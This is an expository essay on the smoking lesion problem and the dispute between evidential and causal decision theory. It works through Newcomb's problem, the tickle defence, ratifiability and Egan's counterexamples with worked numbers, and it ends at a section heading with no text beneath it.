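# The smoking lesion problem and the dispute over evidential decision theory

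## What is the smoking lesion problem, and why did it seem to refute evidential decision theory?

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when unsure what will happen. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer, but smokers get it far more often than non-smokers because a bodily defect (the lesion) produces both a love of smoking and the disease. A woman who knows all this would enjoy smoking and badly wants to avoid cancer. The problem is whether she should smoke.

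Nearly everyone who considers the case agrees that she should smoke, since smoking can't harm her. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen, and it appears to imply that she shouldn't smoke. Critics of EDT have therefore used the case as a counterexample, usually to support causal decision theory (CDT), the view that you should choose the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Smoking does cause lung cancer in the real world, but the example supposes otherwise because the argument requires an act that is correlated with a bad outcome without causing it.

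The lesion is a common cause, meaning that it produces two effects, which are correlated although neither causes the other. Statisticians call this confounding. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws the case as a diagram with one arrow from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer. Papineau (1978), in *Salmon, Statistics and Backwards Causation*, describes how researchers might discover such an arrangement. Suppose that among people with a family history of lung cancer, smokers and non-smokers fell ill equally often, and that the same held among people without one. We would then conclude that smoking does not contribute to the disease. Family history would screen off the correlation, so once you knew someone's family history, you would learn nothing more about their risk from finding out that they smoke. The woman in the thought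 experiment has no such record. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, she can neither observe the lesion nor control whether she has it, so her own smoking looks like a clue that she does.

### Two ways of scoring an act

A person's credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much she wants it. Both theories score an act by multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding up the products, and they part over which probabilities to use. EDT uses probabilities conditional on the act:

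EDT score of act A = the sum, over possible outcomes O, of P(O | A) × U(O)

Here P(O | A) is her credence in the outcome supposing that she does A. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who would rather not study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. If she studies, passing has utility 1 and failing has utility −8. If she has fun instead, passing has utility 5 and failing has utility −2. Whatever the result, she prefers to have had the fun. But studying has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1 and not studying has 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so EDT recommends studying. CDT does too, because studying causally raises her chance of passing.

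The theories come apart when an act indicates something that it does not affect. CDT has several formulations, and the one that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed suits the lesion case best:

CDT score of act A = the sum, over hypotheses K, of P(K) × U(A and K)

Each K describes one way that things she can't influence might be. Its weight is her unconditional credence in K, so what the act would reveal about K doesn't affect the score. Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that this formula and its main rivals agree under fairly modest assumptions. Sjölander's treatment suggests a statistical way to picture the contrast between evidential and causal decision theory. An evidentialist compares the average outcomes of people who smoke with those of people who don't, while a causalist compares how the same population would fare if everyone had to smoke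 and if nobody were allowed to.

### The case in numbers

In Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, smoking is worth 1,000 and escaping death from cancer is worth 1,000,000. 99% of people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does.

Under EDT, smoking then implies the lesion and a 1% chance of avoiding cancer, so its expected utility is 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000. Refraining implies no lesion and a 99% chance of avoiding cancer, so its expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. EDT therefore recommends refraining.

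The argument does not need perfect tracking, which only makes the margin larger. With these payoffs, an evidentialist will refrain if smoking raises her credence in the lesion by a little over 0.1 percentage points compared with refraining, because 0.98 × 1,000,000 × 0.00102 is about 1,000. The EDT score would be the same if smoking caused cancer at the same rates, because the calculation does not depend on why the two go together.

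For CDT, let p be her credence that she will get cancer. Her choice has no effect on whether she gets cancer, so p is the same in both scores. Smoking scores 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000 and refraining scores (1 − p) × 1,000,000. Smoking therefore scores exactly 1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

### The same problem with boxes

The lesion case descends from an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box, A, that holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B. She may take both boxes or B alone. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in B if the prediction was that she would take B alone, and has left B empty otherwise. If utility is measured in dollars, EDT assigns 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 to taking B alone and 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000 to taking both. CDT rates taking both boxes 1,000 higher than taking B alone, because her choice cannot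 change what is already in B.

These are the lesion numbers again. Rename the parts and one problem turns into the other:

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Already fixed before the choice | the prediction | the lesion |
| A sure 1,000 | taking box A as well | smoking |
| The 1,000,000 at stake | a full box B | escaping cancer |
| EDT score for taking the sure 1,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
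| EDT score for forgoing it | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| CDT advantage of taking it | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two problems differ only in why some uncertainty remains. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, while in the smoking lesion problem, 1% of people with the lesion don't get cancer.

The match puts pressure on anyone who would like to treat the two cases differently. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, with the argument that a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke or take one box and refrain. That pairing gave the lesion case its force in the wider dispute. Opinion on Newcomb's problem splits badly, whereas, as Schwarz remarks in the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, almost everyone thinks that refraining from smoking is the wrong advice. A causalist can start from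 the case where people agree and argue by analogy to the other: if forgoing the cigarette is foolish, so is forgoing the thousand dollars. (Yudkowsky and Soares refuse the choice of pairs. They designed their own functional decision theory so that its followers would take one box and also smoke.)

### "Managing the news"

The underlying objection is to what EDT values in an act. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory* (first published in 1981), grants that the evidential theory is simple and elegant but charges it with "an irrational policy of managing the news". The woman who refrains gets good news, because her abstinence suggests that she is free of the lesion, but it has no effect on whether she has it. If she does, she will very probably die of cancer anyway, and she will have gone without cigarettes too. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, makes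 the general complaint that EDT favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would.

An argument about Newcomb's problem in Schwarz's chapter makes the point clearer. In it, a friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to have as much money as possible. She will advise you to take both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, so you know her advice without hearing it. The same argument applies to the smoking lesion. A doctor who had seen the patient's scan, and who cared only about her interests as the problem defines them, would tell her to smoke whether or not the scan showed the lesion.

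An evidentialist may even pay to stay ignorant. In an exercise that Schwarz traces to Skyrms, a demon threatens to reveal what the opaque box holds unless you pay £100,000. You know that if you saw the contents, you would take both boxes, which has an expected payoff of only £51,000 when the predictor is right 95% of the time. EDT favours paying, because you can then take just the opaque box, with an expected payoff of £850,000 after the fee.

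Evidentialists have two arguments in response. Schwarz explains that, on a standard account of desirability, an act's EDT score is its desirability, so causalists have to accept that rational people sometimes reject the more desirable act. EDT also does without the notion of cause, which Bertrand Russell wanted to expel from philosophy altogether. These arguments can be persuasive in Newcomb's problem, where many people already find taking one box sensible, but they only weakly support giving up a harmless pleasure for the sake of a reassuring sign.

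### Why aren't the causalists rich?

One-boxers famously ask why, if taking both boxes is rational, the people who do it end up poor. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, followers of EDT average $990,000 each and followers of CDT average $11,000. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Schwarz compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers, but not because of their tickets. On this view, one-boxers who found a million were lucky to have a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum.

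The business-class reply seems plainly right when the same retort is raised on behalf of non-smokers, who do live longer on average than smokers. The predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to how people choose, so one-boxers find full boxes, but whether people have the lesion does not depend on how they choose. Suppose there are a thousand followers of each theory, and half of each group has the lesion and can therefore expect cancer. The evidentialists all refrain from smoking and average 500,000, while the causalists all smoke and average 501,000. Following EDT leaves each evidentialist 1,000 worse off and prevents no cancer, which is the sense in which Yudkowsky and Soares hold that CDT outperforms EDT here.

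But all thousand causalists in that comparison smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, so smoking is not correlated with the lesion among them. The correlation must come from other people, who choose in some other way, and it is reasonable to ask what a careful deliberator should infer from their habits about whether she has the lesion.

### Where the example came from

The physicist William Newcomb devised his puzzle in 1960, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of a book by the philosopher Ellery Eells, Nozick framed it as a conflict between Richard Jeffrey's expected utility theory, later called "evidential", and dominance, the rule that an act which is better in every possible circumstance is better overall. Hereditary cases have been part of the published debate from the start, since Nozick's paper also discussed an inherited tendency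 that reveals itself in a choice between an academic's life and an athlete's.

Gibbard and Harper's paper circulated in 1976 and was published in 1978. It built on Robert Stalnaker's proposal, in a 1972 letter to Lewis, to weigh each outcome by the probability that it would happen if you were to perform the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits Gibbard and Harper with separating the causal theory from the evidential one, and with distinguishing an act's value as news from its utility in attaining goals.

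The lesion came from Skyrms, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to his 1980 book. In his example, a lesion in the artery wall hardens the arteries and also leads people to take in more cholesterol. The question is whether someone who believes this should accept eggs Benedict for breakfast. That would explain why Yudkowsky and Soares's smoking version rather oddly uses an arterial lesion.

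The smoking example has a real history. In the late 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher argued that a shared genetic cause might explain why smokers get lung cancer, and Eells and Sober's *Common Causes and Decision Theory* cites his *Smoking: The Cancer Controversy* (1959). Tobacco companies promoted the same idea. As Schwarz points out, they assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking, as causalists would, whereas evidentialists would still have quit. Brad Armendt's 1983 dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory*, lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" beside Newcomb's problem among the well-known counterexamples.

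Writers on the lesion case also often cite Eells, who defended the evidential rule. After an article on the subject in 1981, Eells (1982), in *Rational Decision and Causality*, devoted a chapter to what he called "prima facie counterexamples" to the rule, which he thought only appeared to refute it. He agreed that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem was correct, but he wanted to keep the evidential rule. Jeffrey, the rule's architect, had by contrast come to think that causal decision theory gave the right answer, as the 2016 preface records. Two later chapters of Eells's book argue that the evidential rule, properly applied, agrees with causal decision theory in all these cases. The argument depends on what a person already knows about her own desires before she acts. If she has already learned about the lesion from her urge to smoke, lighting the cigarette gives her no further evidence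 of it, and an evidentialist can smoke.

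## Would an evidential decision theorist who knows their own urges smoke after all?

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half have the lesion. Among people with the lesion, 90% get cancer and 90% feel an urge to smoke. Among people without it, 1% get cancer and 10% feel the urge. Of those who feel the urge, 80% smoke, as do 10% of those who don't feel it. The lesion affects who smokes only by producing the urge, and smoking does not affect who gets cancer.

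| | Smokers | Share of smokers who get cancer | Non-smokers | Share of non-smokers who get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who feel the urge | 400 | 81% | 100 | 81% |
| People who do not | 50 | 10% | 450 | 10% |
| Everyone | 450 | 73% | 550 | 23% |

If smoking is again worth 1,000 and escaping cancer 1,000,000, EDT scores smoking at about 269,000 and refraining at about 772,000 for a woman who knows only the bottom row. But a woman who feels the urge should use the top row, where her chance of cancer is 81% whether or not she smokes. Smoking then scores 190,000 and refraining 189,000, so EDT recommends smoking by the same margin as CDT. She got the bad news when she noticed the urge. The urge screens off her smoking from the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence that she has it. Philosophers call the felt urge a "tickle" and this argument the tickle defense.

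### From tickle to metatickle

An agent may not feel anything so convenient, and Eells wanted an argument that didn't depend on it. He replaced the urge with what philosophers call a metatickle, a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes the assumption on which Eells relied. Applied to the lesion, the argument runs as follows:

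1. A rational agent acts on her beliefs and desires, so the lesion can make her smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking the best choice.
2. She believes this about herself.
3. By the time she chooses, she knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. Given those beliefs and desires, the lesion makes no further difference to whether she smokes.
5. So, given those beliefs and desires, her smoking is no evidence of the lesion.

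Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) sets out the move from step 4 to step 5 in symbols. Let T be the full description of her beliefs and desires, L the lesion and S smoking. Step 4 is P(S | T and L) = P(S | T and not L). Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so P(L | T and S) = P(L | T and not S). She is already certain of T, and smoking is connected with cancer only through L. Her credence that she will get cancer is therefore the same whether or not she smokes, so EDT uses the same probabilities as CDT.

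Eells later explained how an agent might come to know T. According to Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), the agent calculates the EDT scores and begins to lean towards an act. She then treats that leaning as new evidence and recalculates, repeating this until nothing changes.

### Jeffrey's ratifiability test

Jeffrey came to a similar view without mentioning common causes. He proposed that we should choose a ratifiable act, meaning one that still looks best once you suppose that you have decided on it. "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen" was his own summary. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a formal definition:

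A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B, U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A)

Here U(B | A) is the CDT score that B would have if the agent learned that she was going to do A. If the woman who knows only the bottom row of the table supposes that she has decided to refrain, her chance of escaping cancer is 77%. Smoking would leave that chance unchanged and give her another 1,000, so refraining is not ratifiable. If she supposes that she has decided to smoke, her chance drops to 27%, but smoking still scores 1,000 more than refraining, so smoking is ratifiable.

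Skyrms's definition requires a judgement about which facts the acts can't influence, and Jeffrey had hoped to do without causal judgements of that sort. Jeffrey's own version relied instead on the difference between deciding on an act and performing it. Bas van Fraassen found a problem with this in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose anything that stopped one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other too. A prisoner who had decided to confess would then be pleased to learn that he had failed to, so confessing is not ratifiable. Jeffrey still thought confessing was right, and according to Sobel he had given up the doctrine by 1983.

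Sobel doubts that such matching slips are plausible, since strokes and traffic accidents don't usually strike two prisoners together. He prefers another counterexample, the Popcorn Problem. A man in a cinema would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast for him to notice, if and only if there is popcorn to buy, and that he will go for popcorn if and only if the signal influences him. If he went, that would therefore be an almost certain sign that there was popcorn. Staying in his seat is sensible, but EDT recommends going, and each round of Eells's deliberation makes him more confident that he will go and therefore that there is popcorn. Going can also be ratifiable when staying is not.

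This objection doesn't apply to the lesion case, because smoking is better whether or not she has the lesion. Once the correlation is gone, EDT has to recommend smoking. In the Popcorn Problem, neither going nor staying is better in every circumstance, so removing the correlation doesn't guarantee the right answer. The tickle defense could therefore succeed in the lesion case without making EDT and causal decision theory agree in every case.

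### How well must she know herself?

Lewis accepted that the tickle defense works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong their desires are before they act. (Abram Demski's later version of the case uses robots that lack this kind of self-knowledge.)

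The invented figures show how serious this objection is. Suppose the woman is 99% sure that she has the urge, and otherwise expects to behave as other people do. If she smokes, her credence that she has the urge rises to 99.9%, and if she refrains, it falls to 95.7%. Her credence that she will get cancer is therefore about three percentage points higher if she smokes than if she refrains. Avoiding that increase is worth 30,000 to her, while the pleasure of smoking is worth only 1,000, so EDT recommends refraining. She would have to be about 99.97% sure of the urge for EDT to recommend smoking. The threshold depends on the payoffs, but when the disease matters this much more than the pleasure, being fairly sure of one's own desires is not enough for EDT to recommend smoking.

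Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of the two theories. CDT is demanding too, since it requires people to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. This reply is reasonable if the aim is to decide which theory better guides an ideal agent, but in making it Huttegger concedes that EDT may mislead people who aren't ideal agents.

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a book-length defence of EDT, Arif Ahmed thinks the demand for self-knowledge is easy to meet in realistic medical cases. A lesion that made people smoke would presumably change what they want, much as addictive drugs do, and people generally know enough about what they currently want. Ahmed concludes that EDT and CDT both recommend smoking. The only realistic cases where he finds the theories disagree are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which neither answer is obviously wrong.

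Schwarz disagrees in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. Decision theory requires only that a person's choice fit her actual beliefs and desires, which it can do even if she knows nothing about them. Ahmed suggests that she would discover her desire to smoke by deliberating. But if she has become certain that she will smoke, she has already made up her mind, and EDT no longer gives refraining a score. If she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, smoking would still be bad news.

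Ahmed has another argument, which requires less self-knowledge. Suppose you know that smoking is worse news than refraining, and that if you refrain, it will be for that reason. Refraining would then be evidence only that you respond to news as EDT recommends, not evidence about whether you have the lesion. So smoking would not be worse news, which contradicts the assumption.

Schwarz answers with a more detailed version of the story. A gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so overwhelming that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that. You slightly prefer to smoke and strongly prefer to avoid cancer. Everyone with the gene smokes, so if you refrain, you can be confident that you don't have it. According to EDT you should refrain, and according to CDT you should smoke. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply, because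 you don't know your own preferences well enough to know that smoking is bad news for you. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the story is coherent, and it is odd that someone could fail to notice whether she had an irresistible craving. But a milder craving, which is easier to overlook, would raise the same problem if the stakes were high enough.

### Does deliberation make the theories agree?

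An agent who can examine her own mind won't necessarily make the correlation disappear by thinking about her choice. As Huttegger explains, Skyrms tested this in the early 1980s with a model of an evidentialist deliberating about Newcomb's problem. She starts undecided and becomes more inclined towards whichever act has the higher EDT score at that moment. Skyrms assumed, in the spirit of Eells and Jeffrey, that the surer she became of her choice, the less evidence it would give her about the opaque box, and that it would give her none once she was certain.

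When she is undecided, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so she moves towards taking one box. As she becomes surer of taking one box, the evidence weakens. With the usual payoffs, she stops when taking one box makes the million only 0.1 percentage points more likely than taking both does, because the two acts then score the same. If she became more inclined to take one box, taking both would look better, and if she became less inclined, taking one would. She ends up nearly sure that she should take one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain about taking both boxes only if she was already close to certain when she began.

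Eells answered that agents often need to decide quickly, and that a sense of urgency would move them out of indecision. Huttegger objects that this adds something to EDT, since a person's haste is not part of her beliefs or her preferences among outcomes. He changes Skyrms's other assumption instead. In his model, the agent keeps learning about her own inclinations for as long as the correlation lasts, even when the two acts have equal scores. She may lean towards taking one box at first, but the correlation keeps shrinking, and she eventually takes both. The result holds for a wide range of models, but he assumes in all of them that the correlation disappears. He defends this assumption by arguing that a rational person has no reason to stop thinking at a tie while there may still be something to learn.

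He does not claim that the correlation always disappears. It can remain if the agent believes that hidden factors also influence her choice, or that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. Huttegger says that such a person doesn't expect to act with "integrity", meaning purely on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. Her position may be uncomfortable, but it doesn't seem irrational, and someone who has just learned that a lesion drives people to smoke might easily share it.

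In some problems, even complete agreement about the evidence doesn't lead to the causalist's answer. Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, where a woman named Tereza learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death is good at predicting where she will be. Survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1. The problem is unstable because as soon as she leans towards one city, she has reason to prefer the other. In a version of causal decision theory that accounts for deliberation, Tereza ends up with a 0.474 probability of fleeing.

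The evidentialist's answer depends on her initial credences and how they change. Her two options tie whenever the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and the probability that he is there if she flees add up to 0.9. If each probability moves towards the other at the same rate, she stays when the sum starts above 0.9, flees when it starts below, and remains undecided when it is exactly 0.9. She could match the causalist only by following another path that happened to stop at 0.474. In Newcomb's problem, the path doesn't matter, because taking both boxes scores higher wherever the correlation has disappeared.

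Skyrms had already proved in 1990 that no coherent and continuous process of deliberation makes EDT and CDT agree in every problem. In his example, a nice demon rewards an agent for doing what it predicted, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. She is certain that the demon is right, so the EDT scores stay at 1 and 2 throughout her deliberation. But if she settles on the first act, the CDT scores are 1 for that act and 0 for the other. These results count against a general reconciliation, but they don't affect the smoking lesion problem if the woman does know her own urges.

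### Could the lesion change her decision theory?

Eells assumed that the lesion doesn't affect which decision rule a person follows. If, for example, it made people more likely to follow causal decision theory, two women with the same beliefs and desires might choose differently, and their choices would still be evidence about the lesion. He thought a rational person's training and general make-up would outweigh any such influence.

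Ahmed calls it absurd to suppose that the lesion makes people smoke by making them accept CDT. If the lesion causes smoking, it should do so even among people who have never heard of it. EDT and CDT give those people the same advice, so making them accept CDT wouldn't make them more likely to smoke. The lesion must therefore work in some other way, and desire is the obvious candidate.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, agrees that this is right for Ahmed's case but invents another for which it isn't. Everybody wants to smoke, though they want to avoid cancer more. At first they all wrongly believe that smoking and cancer are correlated without one causing the other, and some of them smoke while others don't. Later research finds that there really is a correlation, and a randomised trial shows that smoking isn't the cause. Interviews reveal no difference between smokers'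 and non-smokers' beliefs and desires. The only explanation left seems to be that a lesion causes cancer and also inclines people towards a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. No urge gives a person evidence of the lesion before she chooses, so EDT apparently recommends that she not smoke.

Neal thinks she should smoke anyway. If you noticed that people who made what you considered rational decisions got cancer more often than others, you would hardly try to protect yourself by deciding irrationally. Neal also finds Eells's appeal to rational agents unconvincing, since it requires everyone involved to have worked out which decision theory is correct, and philosophers have disagreed about that for decades.

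Neal admits that the story is implausible, but the tickle defense can't rule it out, so a defender of EDT needs a response. She could consistently accept that people in this story should refrain, because they learn from their choices something that an ordinary smoker already knows from her craving. But the tickle defense was supposed to spare evidentialists from giving that advice. Neal suspects that the defense is "too clever" in any case, and that most people say smoking is the right choice simply because they can see that it doesn't cause the cancer.

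### Must she also take both boxes?

The same argument applies to Newcomb's problem, as Eells and Jeffrey intended. If the predictor forecasts a rational agent's choice from her beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, then her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box.

Ahmed accepts the defense in the lesion case but still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. These positions are consistent. In the lesion case, people differ in how much they want to smoke, and each can find out how strong her own desire is. In Newcomb's problem, all the players want money and believe the same description of the game, so a player can't use her own desires and beliefs to work out what the predictor foresaw. Ahmed holds that nobody facing the problem has evidence that relevantly distinguishes her from the others. Her choice therefore remains good evidence about what the box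 contains, and one-boxers do better on average.

Something must still explain why some players take one box and others take two. If it isn't their beliefs or desires, it may well be how they reason. Ahmed dismissed the idea that the lesion works this way, but Neal points out that he allows a common cause to do so in the prisoner's dilemma. Ahmed can reply that a predictor might well study how people reason, whereas a lesion that gets people to smoke need not affect their views on decision theory. Even so, his one-boxing then relies on a kind of correlation that self-knowledge might remove.

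Neal argues against one-boxing with an "impersonal" version of the game. The predictor makes the same prediction for everybody, and fills all the opaque boxes if most people would take one box and none of them if most would take two. Suppose you know only that the share of one-boxers is either 70% or 30%, with equal probability, and that you are a typical player. If you take one box, the probability that the boxes are full is then 70%, so the expected value under EDT is $700,000, compared with $301,000 for taking both. But the boxes are either full for everyone or empty for everyone, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, which puts them in the same position as the smokers in the lesion case. An evidentialist who takes one box here can't say that one-boxers end up richer than the other players.

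### Is holding the urge fixed a kind of causal reasoning?

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, suggests that evidentialists have been imitating causal reasoning without admitting it. A statistician who suspects that a common cause is distorting a correlation will control for that cause, or for something that lies between it and one of its effects. The tickle defense does the same by holding fixed the urge, which lies between the lesion and smoking. Vassend reads Jeffrey's ratifiability test the same way.

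He then describes a choice for which the method isn't enough. Your computer usually works well but occasionally freezes. You know nothing about computers and there is no repair shop nearby, so you should leave it alone. Two claims seem to justify this. Leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work, and tinkering will make it less likely. Suppose your overall credence that it will work next week is 90%. The first claim implies that your credence if you leave it alone is also 90%, and the second implies that your credence if you tinker is lower, say 50%. But your overall credence has to be an average of the two, weighted by how likely you are to do each, so any chance that you will tinker brings it below 90%. An evidentialist therefore can't accept both claims, and holding other factors fixed doesn't help. A causalist can accept both, because she takes the 90% to describe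 the computer when nobody interferes with it.

An evidentialist can still reach the right decision if she thinks the computer is more likely to work given that she leaves it alone than she thinks it is overall. Vassend considers this a real drawback, because going to the cinema would then count as good news about the computer. The drawback seems fairly small, since learning that she went to the cinema instead of tinkering does give her information relevant to whether the computer will work.

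Vassend's other complaint is harder to dismiss. If evidentialists could choose their probabilities freely, they could copy the causalist's figures and get the causalist's answer every time, and the two theories would no longer differ. So they need a reason for holding the urge fixed that doesn't come from a diagram of causes. The woman who feels a craving has one, because under EDT she must use everything she knows, including that she has the craving. If she is unsure what she wants, she can't hold her desires fixed in this way, even if she knows exactly how the lesion works.

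## Do Egan's cases refute causal decision theory, and what should someone unsure between the theories do?

Lesion cases can be a problem for causal decision theory too. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007), Andy Egan describes choices in which an act is evidence that it will cause harm. In the smoking lesion case, by contrast, smoking is only evidence of harm that the lesion causes.

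Egan's best-known example is the Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is almost certain that he is not a psychopath, and quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it would not turn him into one. CDT uses his present credence that he is a psychopath, which is low, so pressing looks likely to do good and unlikely to kill him. But if he presses, he is probably a psychopath and about to die. Many philosophers think he should not press, as EDT advises.

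In Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a rival. She has practised and expects to hit him. But a certain brain lesion tends to make people attempt murder and also makes their hands shake when they fire. Most people who shoot therefore miss, and a miss would be very bad for Mary. The philosopher James Joyce gives shooting a utility of −30 if she has the lesion and 10 if she doesn't, and gives not shooting a utility of 0. If p is her credence that she has the lesion, then:

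CDT score of shooting = 10 × (1 − p) − 30 × p = 10 − 40p

CDT favours shooting when p is below 25%. Suppose that 80% of people who shoot have the lesion, compared with 10% of people who don't, and that Mary thinks there is a 5% chance that she will shoot. Then p is 13.5% and shooting scores 4.6. EDT uses the 80% figure instead, so shooting scores −22 and EDT recommends not shooting.

A causalist can't defend shooting the way she defends smoking, because shooting is better only if Mary doesn't have the lesion. Egan did not go back to EDT, since he thought it was wrong about smoking. He admitted that he had no theory that got all the cases right.

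### What happens if Mary keeps thinking?

Joyce replied in 2012 that a causalist shouldn't act on her initial credences when she can easily get more evidence, and that Mary can get it by deliberating. As she leans towards shooting, she becomes more confident that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion. Once p passes 1/4, not shooting looks better, so her choice is unstable in the same way as Tereza's in Death in Damascus. With the figures above, she settles when she thinks there is a 21% chance that she will shoot. Her credence in the lesion is then 1/4 and both acts score 0. CDT permits either act at that point, so on Joyce's view it never required her to shoot.

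Schwarz reaches a similar view of the button in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*. If pressing were the rational choice, and Paul knew he was rational, he would expect to press and could not stay confident that he wasn't a psychopath. Schwarz thinks CDT recommends a state of indecision in such cases. Suppose pressing is worth −90 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, doing nothing is worth 0, and all psychopaths press but nobody else does. Paul should then be 10% inclined to press and 90% inclined to do nothing, because this gives the two acts the same expected value.

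Ahmed finds it odd that Paul could be 90% confident of doing one thing while indifferent between it and the alternative, as if he had given up control of his own choice. Schwarz compares him to someone choosing between two equally good stacks of hay, who can pick one and be confident of taking it without preferring it. But that person can simply decide, whereas deciding gives Paul a reason to change his mind. Schwarz suggests that something below conscious reasoning may have to choose for him.

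In his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), MacAskill makes two further objections to Joyce. First, most people intuitively think pressing the button would be a mistake, but Joyce's view permits it. Second, if engineers wired the button to Paul's brain so that it went off as soon as he began to intend to press it, he would have no chance to take in the evidence from his own deliberation. CDT would then recommend forming the intention, which seems just as foolish as pressing the original button.

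The recommended indecision also does badly when we compare groups. Suppose 1,000 people in Paul's position all become 10% inclined to press, and the 100 psychopaths among them are the ones who do. The group averages −9, whereas it would have averaged 0 if everyone had pressed the button or if no one had. In the smoking lesion problem, the causalists came out 1,000 ahead of the evidentialists. Here they come out behind, because the only people who press are those whom pressing kills. A causalist can reply that nobody in the group knew which kind of person they were, but this is a weak defence, since a simple policy of leaving the button alone would have kept everyone alive.

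### Does taking both boxes commit you to pressing the button?

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't already refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. In *Push the Button* (2012) he supports this by appealing to the transitivity of preference, the principle that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. Schwarz sets out the version in Ahmed's later book, which involves two buttons. Button A is Egan's. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it is no evidence that you are one, and it carries a small fee. The argument goes as follows:

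1. If the choice is between button B and doing nothing, you should press B. With a fee of 1 and a 5% credence that you are a psychopath, pressing B scores 4 and doing nothing scores 0.
2. If you have to press one of the buttons, the choice has the form of Newcomb's problem. Pressing A is bad news, but it saves you the fee whether or not you are a psychopath. Anyone who takes both boxes should press A.
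3. So A is better than B, and B is better than doing nothing.
4. So A is better than doing nothing, which means that you should press Egan's button.

Ahmed defends EDT, but protecting CDT from this counterexample can help his case. Many philosophers hoped to amend CDT so that it still recommended taking both boxes but no longer recommended pressing the button. If Ahmed's argument works, they can't do both, and those who find pressing absurd would have to reconsider taking both boxes. Noonan draws this conclusion from the same form of argument in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*. He agrees with Ahmed that if taking both boxes is rational, so is pressing, but he is sure that pressing is irrational, so he rejects taking both boxes.

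Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A depends on what else you could do, because the alternatives affect what you expect yourself to do. If you must press one button, CDT says to press A, and you should become confident that you are a psychopath and will get −90. If you can also do nothing, you should end up only 10% inclined to press A, and pressing it scores 0. The preferences in step 3 come from different states of belief, so they can't be combined.

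Noonan tries to block this by combining all three options in a single choice. He argues that B must still beat doing nothing and A must still beat B, so removing B can't make A worse than doing nothing. But on Schwarz's account, someone facing the three options should again settle on a 10% credence that she is a psychopath. At that credence, pressing B scores −1, so it doesn't beat doing nothing. Noonan objects that she still has the original reason to prefer B, since pressing B would be no sign of psychopathy. That is a good reason for an evidentialist, but a causalist's credence that she is a psychopath also reflects the chance that she will press A.

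The argument therefore works against a causalist who acts on her initial credences, but not against one who accepts Joyce's account of deliberation. The second causalist can take both boxes without being required to press the button, but she can't say that pressing it would be a mistake.

### Can a person hedge between the theories?

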